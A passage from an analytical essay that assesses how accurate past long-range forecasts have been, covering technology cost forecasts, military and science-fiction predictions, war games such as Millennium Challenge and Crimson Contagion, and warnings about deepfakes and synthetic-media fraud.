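The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress for almost every technology. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying given how often the experts' earlier ranges missed the actual cost.

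The experts made their forecasts in advance, while the researchers ran the models afterwards, starting from past years. That may favour the models, because people tend to pick ones that have already worked. The six technologies also shared policies and market conditions, so they were not six independent tests. One of the researchers makes a similar point in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, and asks for more research before anyone generalises. Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, so forecasters can't fix the problem just by assuming faster progress.

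Trend models also need past data, and a technology that nobody has sold has no production record. Even in a young industry, analysts have to decide whether building one design makes other designs cheaper, and whether experience in one country lowers costs in another. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that forecasts can differ substantially depending on these choices, even when analysts agree on the rate of learning.

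*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a compromise that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024. Instead of forecasting a technology's cost, experts rate how complex its parts are and how much customising each one needs. The researchers then apply the rates of cost reduction seen in technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert and colleagues tried this on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. A drone engineer could help in the same way by describing the machine, and researchers could then project its price from the history of similar machines. But the technologies in the test were all established by then, so it doesn't show that the method works on one that nobody has built.

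### Why the success rates differ so much

In 1972 somebody predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Muehlhauser lists this among the forecasts precise enough to judge. Measurements in Hawaii averaged about 370 parts per million in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast was wrong. But it would have counted as a success under the rule Fye and colleagues used, because five years is well within 30% of the forecast's 28-year span. Graders who gave partial credit might have called it mostly true.

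The measured accuracy of the military forecasts depends heavily on the definition of success. Kott and Perconti's average grade was 76%, but 81% of the forecasts were at least half true. If half true isn't good enough, the figure falls to 73%. Their most generous figure, 89%, is the share of forecasts that pointed to a promising area of research, whether or not anyone had built the system. That may interest a research director, but not somebody who wanted to know whether a weapon would exist by 2020. Their 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, puts the accuracy at "76% or better".

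Kott and Perconti also had a lot of discretion. They left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, which probably removed many that would have scored badly under a strict reading. They turned cautious statements, such as that a weapon might be possible if research went well, into flat predictions that it would be available. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those they thought knew most. These choices are defensible, but both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research. Their paper appeared in 2018, so the graders were judging the forecasts two years early.

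Some forecasts are easier than others. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can build an impressive record by predicting, for example, that the world population will be above five billion in ten years. The military list included some pairs of opposing forecasts, such as one that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft and another that no ground or air platform would have one. At most one forecast in such a pair can be right, so we learn little from the pair about how well forecasters did as a group.

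Famous forecasts make forecasting look more accurate than it is, because people remember the ones that came true. In 1964 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov described the world of 2014, and when that year came the press widely praised his accuracy. A later count of predictions across much of his non-fiction found that he was right 44% of the time. The National Academies list several inventions that fiction anticipated, including Jules Verne's submarine, but warn that these examples were chosen in hindsight and that many more imagined technologies never appeared.

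All these success rates leave out the technologies that nobody predicted, so a forecaster who made ten correct predictions but missed the weapon that decided the war would score 100%. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

### Does the record support any conclusion?

Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that it supports very few. Besides the problems of wording and missing probabilities, he found that even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year and left some doubt about what counted as a city. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to score them. He also commissioned the Fye study's researchers to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts, and found it difficult to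 learn from for many of the same reasons.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, was more positive. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by three science fiction writers, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts, which reduces the hindsight problem. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend behind it).

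The table shows how many predictions made at least 30 years ahead were correct. It excludes ambiguous cases and near misses. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions | Difficult ones | Difficult, about technology, with a definite date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

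Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's record, found Clarke's solid but hard to judge, and thought Heinlein's looked really bad. Asimov, for example, correctly predicted a phone with a screen for studying documents and reading passages from books, but wrongly predicted ground traffic that floated a foot or two above the road. Across several studies, Karnofsky sees a pattern of people getting 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right but often expressing far too much confidence in them.

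These success rates are uncertain. If the 69 ambiguous cases and near misses count as failures, the three writers' combined rate falls from 44% to 37%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions passed the strictest filter. Some of the grading was also too harsh. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that Arb had marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than 50 years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later.

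Karnofsky also had a stake in the result, because he was arguing that people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously, and a respectable record for past futurists helped his case. He expects today's AI forecasters to do better because they spend more time on their forecasts and state probabilities. That is plausible, but the science fiction writers' scores can't confirm it, since those writers gave no probabilities.

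Still, he has enough evidence to reject the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless. The three writers got 25 of their 62 difficult predictions right. Most specific things that someone could predict 50 years ahead never happen, so the 50% expected from a coin flip is the wrong comparison. But nobody knows what a typical well-informed person of the 1960s would have scored on the same list, and without that baseline we can't measure the writers' skill. Muehlhauser is therefore right that planners can take little from the record. It gives no good reason to attach a 44% chance, or any other particular number, to a new forecast about 2056.

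Both of them could accept that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. Karnofsky cites two gradings of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were graded true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The two gradings used different judges, but the drop in accuracy fits what Fye and colleagues found.

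### Forecasts of harm

Nearly all of these studies score forecasts of whether a device would exist, when it would arrive, or what it would cost. Wise also compared predictions about technologies with predictions about their effects, and found the predictions about effects significantly less accurate. This comparison is the closest any of these collections comes to testing forecasts of harm, although the effects include benefits too. In an earlier essay, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression that futurists were fairly good at judging what would be feasible but showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences.

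Kott and Perconti deliberately left out predictions about how armies would fight, though they thought many of those were prescient. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. One forecast on their list was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. Because it describes only what a weapon could do, it could count as entirely true without the drones hurting anyone. Kott later told the National Academies committee that surprise usually comes from when and how people deploy a technology, rather than from the technology itself.

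Kahn and Wiener's forecast about nuclear excavation was one of their worst, and it might have been better if they had thought harder about harm. The technology was physically possible, since American engineers had already blasted a huge crater in Nevada with a nuclear explosive in 1962. But the explosion also spread radioactive fallout, and public opposition, which had no obvious place in a list of feasible inventions, helped to end the American programme in the 1970s.

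A few old forecasts named a harm or something close to it. The 1972 carbon dioxide forecast correctly predicted a rise but overestimated it by about a quarter, and it covered the cause of a harm rather than the damage. In 1983 Asimov wrote that by 2019 the consequences of waste and pollution would become "more apparent and unbearable". Arb's graders marked this correct, although the prediction didn't specify which consequences or how bad they would be. Heinlein correctly predicted that humanity would neither die out nor end war, but the prediction about survival could only be scored if it came true.

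In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich made the period's boldest forecast of harm, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed a few million. The forecast was about population and food rather than a new technology, but it gave a date and a rough number, so it can be scored as a false alarm. John Vanston, chairman of the forecasting firm Technology Futures, argues that the best forecasts often look wrong because people act to prevent the harm. That is a weak defence of Ehrlich, because India was already importing high-yielding wheat seed before his book appeared.

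## War games and exercises that were followed by the real event

Paul Ehrlich specified the decade and rough death toll of the famine he predicted, so anyone can check that he was wrong. War gamers seldom make such specific predictions. Much of their reputation for foresight comes from famous games that were followed by similar events, but most of these games matched the events less closely than the usual story suggests.

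### The war in the Pacific

In the 1920s and 1930s, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war with Japan. Many in the navy wanted the fleet to sail straight from Hawaii to relieve the Philippines. According to *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006), the games kept indicating that the fleet would need bases on the way, in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands. Supporters of the direct route held out until the mid-1930s.

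During the war, US forces did capture bases in the Marshalls and Marianas as they crossed the Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the fleet and had studied at the college, later exaggerated when he wrote that nothing in the war had come as a surprise except the kamikazes, pilots who deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships. The attack on Pearl Harbor had also surprised the fleet badly.

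The finding about bases was sound. It came from many games and depended largely on distance and supply, which a game can represent fairly well. The kamikaze attacks depended on a choice that the American players had apparently not imagined anyone making, although every game included aircraft and ships. The games also produced no probability or date for a Japanese attack.

Japanese officers held a war game before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, and it has become a standard example of umpires overruling unwelcome results. In the usual version, given in the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), several Japanese carriers sank in the game, and the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors.

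Rubel, who mentions only one carrier, defends the umpires' decision to put it back in the game. A dice roll had given level-flying bombers a very unlikely hit, since such bombers had rarely managed to hit ships. In the real battle, dive-bombers from American carriers sank four Japanese carriers, while the level bombers based on Midway hit none. The sinking in the game therefore shouldn't count as a forecast of the real ones, because it had a different cause.

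One player came much closer to the real battle by asking what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese force while it was attacking Midway, which is roughly what they did. The planners seem to have ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to write another. They did not even order more searches in the direction an ambush might come from.

The question exposed a weakness in the plan, but the game could not show how likely an ambush was, because that depended on whether the Americans knew the plan. They had learned much of it by breaking a Japanese naval code.

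### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 the US military spent $250 million on an exercise called Millennium Challenge. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, some in live units and others controlling simulated ones. The command wanted to assess Rapid Decisive Operations, a concept for winning wars quickly.

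Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red side, a Gulf power resembling Iran. When Blue, the American side, sent an ultimatum ending with a demand for surrender, he attacked first. Red launched missiles from the ground, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent out speedboats full of explosives, sinking sixteen warships in about ten minutes, according to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026).

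The directors refloated the ships and continued the exercise. They told Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could target them, and forbade it to shoot down incoming aircraft. Van Riper stepped down and warned in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that the limits on Red could distort the evaluation of the concepts. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained Red's play so that Blue would win.

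Refloating the fleet was defensible, since thousands of people still had weeks of other things to practise. The mistake was to treat the rest of the exercise as a test of whether Blue would win.

Commentators have since linked the game to more than one war. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) describes it as foreshadowing the difficulties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Just Security treats it as an accurate prediction of Iran's conduct in the war that began on 28 February 2026. HotAir's *America Lost an Infamous Wargame to Iran That's Why We're Winning Now* (2026) draws the opposite lesson about the same war, that the United States was winning because it had lost the game.

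The most famous part of the game did not happen in 2026. The United States and Israel struck first and, by Just Security's own account, destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy before it could put to sea. The game's broader finding, that a weaker country could use cheap weapons and loosely connected units to frustrate a stronger one, has held up better. Mann judges in *Contesting the Littoral Terrain* (August 2026) that American forces failed to control the Strait of Hormuz despite consistent tactical success. Iran contested the strait with fast boats, mines, drones and missiles fired from the shore.

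Van Riper's attack showed one way a modern fleet's defences could fail. It provided no estimate of how likely Iran would be to try this, and a single attack under one set of rulings is weak evidence of how often it would work.

### "The Day After" in cyberspace

In the first half of 1995, RAND ran an exercise for the Pentagon about attacks through computer networks, a threat with almost no precedent at the time. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that RAND ran the exercise six times, revising it along the way. More than 170 people took part, including generals, senior officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies.

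Participants acted as advisers to the US president during a crisis in the spring of 2000 in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. They first dealt with the opening of the crisis ("the day of"), then with the aftermath of a major attack ("the day after"). Finally, they returned to the present ("the day before") to decide what the government could do to prevent it. At each step they edited a draft memo to the president. Because everyone advised the same side, this was closer to a tabletop exercise than to a war game.

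Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) lists some of the scenario's events, including a train crash caused by malicious software and cash machine failures at two banks. The table compares five events from the scenario with the most similar real events that followed.

| Scenario, set in or before 2000 | Nearest later event |
|---|---|
| Cash machines fail at Georgia's two largest bank chains | From 2011 to 2013, hackers working for Iran overloaded the websites of dozens of US financial companies |
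| Iran and its allies attack Saudi computer networks | In 2012, malicious software wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and US officials blamed Iran |
| Most of Cairo loses power, possibly through sabotage | In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off more than 200,000 electricity customers in Ukraine for several hours |
| Thieves take $1.2 billion electronically from a Saudi bank | In 2016, hackers linked to North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank |
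| Malicious software crashes an American passenger train | In 2008, a teenager with a modified remote control derailed trams in Łódź, Poland |

These are respectable matches for 1995, but in the scenario such attacks accompanied a single military crisis, while the real events were spread over about eight years and several countries. The earliest came eight years after the scenario's date. Molander and colleagues acknowledged that they had packed the most severe threats they could find into a short period, so the scenario was not a guide to what was likely.

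Much of the later damage also came from events unlike the one in the exercise. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malicious software that spread around the world, costing companies an estimated $10 billion. In 2021 a criminal gang seeking a ransom, with no link to a war or foreign ultimatum, caused an American company to shut down a major fuel pipeline for several days.

The general points that Molander and colleagues drew from the exercises were more accurate than the plot. They wrote that attacks would be cheap to mount, that crime and war would be hard to tell apart, and that victims might not know who had attacked them. All three points proved true and would have been useful to a government that didn't know which attack would come first.

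Molander and colleagues looked for a consensus on how serious the threat was and found none, though people in most groups became more worried during the exercise. They may have been learning real facts about weak networks, but the experiments on scenarios suggest that several hours with a vivid story would have raised their estimates anyway. The exercise had no comparison group that read the facts without the story. In a shorter summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), Molander and colleagues called the danger "largely a hypothetical problem".

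They nevertheless made firm recommendations, including a single leader for the issue in the president's office and a protected core of essential networks. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Nextgov that such exercises have "a lot of influence" because senior people take part. He also thought it was a bad idea to protect the government's networks while leaving the rest of the country's open to attack.

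The full report describes broad support for exploring the protected core, but one of the seven teams in the June session judged it neither feasible nor affordable. In 1998 President Clinton did appoint a national coordinator whose job included protecting computer networks. Other studies had urged similar steps by then, so it is hard to say how much the exercise influenced the decision.

### Crimson Contagion

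From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a pandemic exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of bird flu in China and carried it home. Participants joined the scenario 47 days after its first American case. Five months after the exercise, the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. Government Technology wrote in 2020 that the exercise had "almost eerily played out in real life".

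The designers had chosen the disease, its Chinese origin and its severity, so nothing that happened during play was evidence of how likely those details were. HHS also told the players at the start that 586,000 Americans were projected to die and that there was a 90% chance the pandemic would be very severe. These figures described an imaginary virus that was already spreading and were not estimates of the chance of a pandemic in 2020.

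The players did find gaps in preparation. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concluded that the department was supposed to lead the response but had no means of assigning tasks to other departments and too little money to pay for their help. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports. States were unsure how to request supplies and closed schools at different times. Similar problems appeared within weeks of Covid-19's arrival.

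The finding on disaster funding held up less well, because officials identified a real legal doubt but did not foresee how a president under pressure would resolve it. HHS thought the federal disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because the law does not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. Officials at the exercise also noted that no president had used the law for a natural outbreak. In March 2020 President Trump used it anyway, and by mid-April he had declared a major disaster in every state.

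The Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, according to New York Times reporting relayed by HuffPost. In fairness, HHS dated its final report January 2020, and nobody could have built a mask industry in the few months after the exercise, but deciding which department was in charge would have taken less time.

### Why a match proves little

If organisations around the world held 500 exercises, each containing ten striking events, and each event had a 1% chance of recognisably resembling a real event within the next ten years, about 50 of the 5,000 would seem to have come true even if the designers had no foresight. Journalists would write about some of those 50 and have no reason to look up the other 4,950.

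RAND's cyber exercise shows how easily scenarios that don't come true are forgotten. Before choosing a scenario about Iran, the team sketched three other crises. In these, China attacked Taiwan in about 2005, a Russian crime group tried to divert nuclear material to Iran in about 1999, and a Mexican government faced revolution in about 1998. None of these events happened near those dates. It would be unfair to call the sketches false alarms, because RAND had not offered them as forecasts, but a war over Taiwan in 2005 would probably have made that sketch famous.

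Secrecy makes the selection bias worse. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive requested Van Riper's critique in 2013, and the government released it in 2024. Anyone trying to compare all the Pentagon's games with later events would have to rely mostly on those that players had leaked or sponsors were happy to publish.

Even a complete record would contain many games that organisers ran only once. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a small Red fleet scored a hit only when a ten-sided die came up one or two. Red rolled five hits in a row, which had a probability of about three in ten thousand, and crushed a larger Blue fleet. A thousand repetitions would have shown the students that this was a freak result, but after one game they could only suspect that something was wrong with the rules.

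### What a game can be valid about

Some findings hold even if the scenario never happens. Rubel mentions a game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it to arrive. That requirement would apply in any disaster, and officials could confirm it by reading the rules. Several gaps found in Crimson Contagion were of the same kind, which is why the exercise was useful for a coronavirus even though HHS had designed it around flu.

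Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's war-gaming department, calls the knowledge a game provides about a future conflict "indicative", meaning that the game can at best point to possibilities and to some likely links between causes and effects. He thinks games are most useful for problems that nobody understands well enough to handle with statistics. Someone still has to judge whether a link seen in the game would hold in reality.

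What a war game's result can show depends on how its battles are decided. Rubel thinks analysts can work backwards from the outcome to its causes if fixed rules decide every battle and those rules represent reality well. When umpires decide freely, they sometimes start with the situation the sponsor needs next and invent a plausible way to reach it. Such a game may still expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel says it cannot show who would win.

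Players can also distort a game. They take more risks than real commanders because nobody will die and nothing happens after the last move. In the Naval War College's Global 2000 game, a small group of experts played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made fast, aggressive decisions, and the Blue side won a crushing victory. The college concluded that rapid command was very valuable. Rubel, who had watched, thought the leaders' behaviour was too unrealistic for the game to support this conclusion.

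Rubel also warns against trying to solve these problems by counting how often a result appears across different games. If one type of ship sinks in two games, the umpires in one of them may have sunk it only to see how headquarters handled the report. The same senior experts also often attend several games and repeat their opinions. Counting makes sense when organisers repeat the same game with new players, as Green did in his role-play experiments.

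Professional war gamers have also tried to define validity. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) says a game is valid only if the sponsor's objectives suit a game and shape its design, people play it as designed, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. A game is useful if participants gain something and people act on it with an observable effect on national security, even a negative one.

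The group calls these conditions necessary but insufficient. None of them requires a game's findings to agree with later events, so a game could meet them all and still be wrong about everything that mattered. Requiring the sponsor's acceptance is particularly strange, because planners who don't want to hear about an ambush can make a game invalid by rejecting it.

The group's advice on deception is more convincing. It worries most about games that look valid and lead the sponsor into a bad decision. Scientific fraud tends to occur when researchers think they already know the answer, feel career pressure, and work in a field where nobody expects exact replication. The group finds all three conditions in war gaming. It recommends using independent reviewers, barring sponsors from playing on the Blue team or umpiring, and making sure Blue can lose.

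### Are games meant to predict?

When a war game doesn't match the real event that follows, war gamers commonly reply that games are not meant to predict. Rubel agrees that a war game can never be truly predictive, because chance affects real wars in ways no player controls. But he also accepts that knowledge is useful to a decision maker only if it indicates what different choices would lead to, and to that extent it has to be predictive.

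The reply is fair when critics demand the date of a war or the probability of a pandemic. None of the five cases supplied either, and their organisers mostly did not claim to. But the reply does not excuse the advice that organisers give after a game, which nearly always includes a prediction about what will happen if the advice is followed. RAND recommended protecting a core of essential networks on the assumption that this would keep the country working during an attack. HHS said it would need more than $10 billion immediately in a pandemic like the one it had imagined.

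Organisers also seek realism that would be pointless if they didn't care what would really happen. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, the largest game in the Naval War College's history, with more than 700 participants. The organisers used computer models to bring combat results closer to what would happen in real combat, so that the game would yield information applicable to real situations.

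Defenders of war games who count the matches as evidence for the method should also count the mismatches as evidence against it. For example, anyone who cites Nimitz's praise in favour of the Newport games should also weigh Pearl Harbor and the kamikazes against them.

### A record that could be scored

A game's organisers could make its claims easier to check. Before play, they would list everything they had written into the scenario, so that nobody could later mistake an input for a finding. During play, they would record each ruling that an umpire changed, with the original result and the reason. Afterwards, they would separate claims about the present, such as who has legal authority, from claims about what people would do. Officials could immediately check the claims about the present.

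Claims about behaviour need a condition, a deadline and a probability. After the prison game, for example, the organisers might write: "If at least 20 prisons install nets by the end of 2028, inspectors will find more smuggling by staff at those prisons within two years." If fewer than 20 prisons install nets, nobody gets a score.

The organisers would also ask the same question of similar people who had read the briefing but not played. Suppose the players say 70% and the readers say 40%. If smuggling by staff increases, the players get a Brier score of 0.09 and the readers 0.36. If it doesn't, the players get 0.49 and the readers 0.16. One question would not be enough, but a few dozen from different games would begin to show whether playing improves people's forecasts or only makes them more confident.

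Someone other than the sponsor would have to keep the list and publish every score, including those from forgotten games. Secret games could go on a secret list, with a date for releasing the totals. Some questions would never be resolved because the crisis didn't happen or officials fixed the weakness first. Even so, the list would give future readers a statement of what the organisers thought each game had shown, written before anyone knew which war to compare it with. Readers lack such a statement for Millennium Challenge.

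## What each method predicted about synthetic media, and what happened

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person. Several groups published warnings about it between 2018 and 2023, and enough has happened since to check many of them. The forecasters compared here held workshops, wrote scenarios, ranked crimes, worked through the problem alone or made a bet, and none of their six forecasts came from a war game.

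### Six forecasts

In February 2017, 36 people met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, they split into groups to think of attacks and defences. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on those discussions to describe attacks that were already possible or might become so within five years. The report expected criminals to imitate people's voices. It also described realistic fake videos of national leaders and messages tailored to individual voters in swing districts. It gave no probabilities, and said the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts".

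Two people from the Oxford workshop, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and the technology researcher Tim Hwang, were soon involved in a much more precise forecast. It was a wager, for cocktails, on whether by the end of 2018 a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it.

The 2019 panel on AI crime met for a workshop at University College London and looked 15 years ahead. Its delegates ranked 18 kinds of crime and put audio and video impersonation at the top.

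Bateman (2020) wrote ten scenarios in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, after discussing the subject with more than 30 experts. For each, he described how criminals already committed the crime, imagined how synthetic media could make it more effective, and judged whether they would find it worth the effort of switching. He expected skilled criminals to use deepfakes in elaborate schemes and many others to keep their older tricks. He saw no serious danger to the financial system as a whole.

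Hwang (2020) made his own forecast in *Deepfakes*, written for a NATO research centre in Latvia. He argued that easy face-swapping apps would become less of a threat as they spread, because each fake they produced would help researchers train software to detect later ones. He thought the greater danger was a few fakes that a well-funded campaign had made with its own tools and saved for a crucial moment.

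The last forecast, about text, came from a January 2023 report on language models and influence operations by researchers from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, who drew on a workshop they had held in 2021. They expected the models to make propaganda cheaper and let more groups produce it. They also thought the text might be more persuasive, and harder to spot because propagandists would no longer need to keep posting the same message.

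### How the London workshop ranked crimes

The London organisers collected examples of AI crime from research papers, news reports and fiction. They then invited 31 delegates: 14 from universities, ten from the public sector (including police and defence) and seven from private companies. The delegates worked in six groups with mixed backgrounds. They rated the examples and could add their own.

Each group rated the crimes on four scales:

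- **Harm** to victims or society, assuming the crime succeeded.
- **Profit** to the criminal, which could be money, terror or damage to someone's reputation.
- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be.
- **Difficulty of defeat**, or how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

For each scale, the group placed sticky notes on a grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 squares and scored from −3 to +3. The delegates had to compare crimes with each other because only six squares scored above zero. A group that thought ten crimes were extremely harmful could not record that opinion.

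The organisers merged similar crimes, averaged the groups' scores and rescaled them so that the average crime scored zero on each scale. They then combined the four scores:

Severity = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad the result would be. Taking the lower sum keeps a crime from ranking high if it would be devastating but nearly impossible, or easy but trivial. To avoid false precision, the organisers sorted the final scores into eight levels.

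The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Crime | Achievability + difficulty of defeat | Harm + profit | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice | 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fake nude pictures of a classmate | 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2 | −1.5 − 0.7 = −2.2 | −2.2 |

The two crimes are equally easy to get away with, but the second ranks far lower because the delegates in this example thought it did little harm. If they had scored its harm at 1.2 instead of −1.5, its severity would have been 0.5.

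The real workshop had no category for sexual imagery. The closest was AI-assisted stalking, which also covered domestic abuse and other crimes in coercive relationships, and it ended up in the lowest group. The organisers explained that these crimes can be extremely damaging, but each focuses on a single person and so has "no meaningful scope for operating at scale".

That reasoning leaves out the harm done when many offenders each target one person. Suppose a country has four million secondary school pupils and one in 200 becomes the subject of a fake nude picture in a year. That makes 20,000 victims, even if no offender targets more than one person. None of the four scales measured how many people would want to commit the crime.

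### Sexual deepfakes

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when internet users began putting famous women's faces into pornographic videos. In 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfakes it had found online were pornographic, a figure that Bateman cited. Most of the forecasters wrote after this harm had begun, so the remaining question was how far it would spread.

Sexual deepfakes spread to schools. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than 20 girls. South Korean police recorded 180 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, and about four-fifths of the people they arrested in 2024 were teenagers. Publicity probably accounts for some of that rise, because it encouraged victims to report. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs.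 The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Brundage and colleagues could hardly have discussed deepfakes at a workshop held months before the first ones appeared. They added a paragraph about them before publication, but treated the pornographic videos mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they saw. The women in the videos were already victims, because a fake nude picture can humiliate someone even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

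Bateman understood the technology better than the other forecasters. He wrote that software could already make a moving deepfake from one photograph, so someone could mass-produce fake pornography from pictures on social media. But his subject was finance, so he considered how blackmailers might use it. He thought a major shift to deepfakes was unlikely, because ordinary blackmail already paid well and took little skill. In 2023 the FBI warned that blackmailers were using altered sexual images. Schoolboys also made such images of their classmates, but usually not for money.

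### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Fraud with a cloned voice had also begun before Bateman wrote. In 2019 a British employee sent $243,000 to criminals after a call from someone who sounded like his German chief executive. The victim's insurer thought the criminals had used commercial voice-cloning software, though a skilled mimic could have made the same call.

Bateman suggested that criminals could go further by faking a face during a live video call, where poor picture quality would hide the flaws. A fraud in January 2024 closely matched this scenario. An employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fake, and the employee transferred about $25 million.

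Bateman's ten scenarios fitted other frauds less well. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a scheme that used deepfakes to start online romances and took about $46 million from the victims. Bateman had written about criminals who impersonate relatives or officials, but none of his scenarios involved a fake romantic partner.

Bateman also considered fabricated private remarks, meaning fake recordings of a public figure speaking in private, and imagined a chief executive as the victim. In January 2024 a recording spread of a school principal near Baltimore apparently making racist comments, and police later charged the school's athletic director with faking it. The technique was the one Bateman had described, but the culprit and the target were much less prominent than he had in mind.

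His judgement about the wider financial system has held up so far. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, pushed down American share prices, which recovered within minutes. Two months earlier, without any deepfake to prompt them, depositors had tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Social media helped to spread the panic, but the bank's losses were real.

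The total cost of AI fraud is still unclear. Americans reported losing $667 million to impostor scams in 2019, according to Bateman, and $2.95 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Cloned voices may explain some of that increase, but victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic, and the total also includes phone scams that didn't use one.

### Elections

No deepfake met the terms of the 2018 wager, so the people who bet against one won. People repeated the warnings before the 2020 US election and again in 2024. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election".

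To check what happened in 2024, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. Their essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

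Propagandists often didn't use AI. In the United States, fact-checkers at the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down videos and old pictures with false captions, as AI-made fakes. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as AI-made ones.

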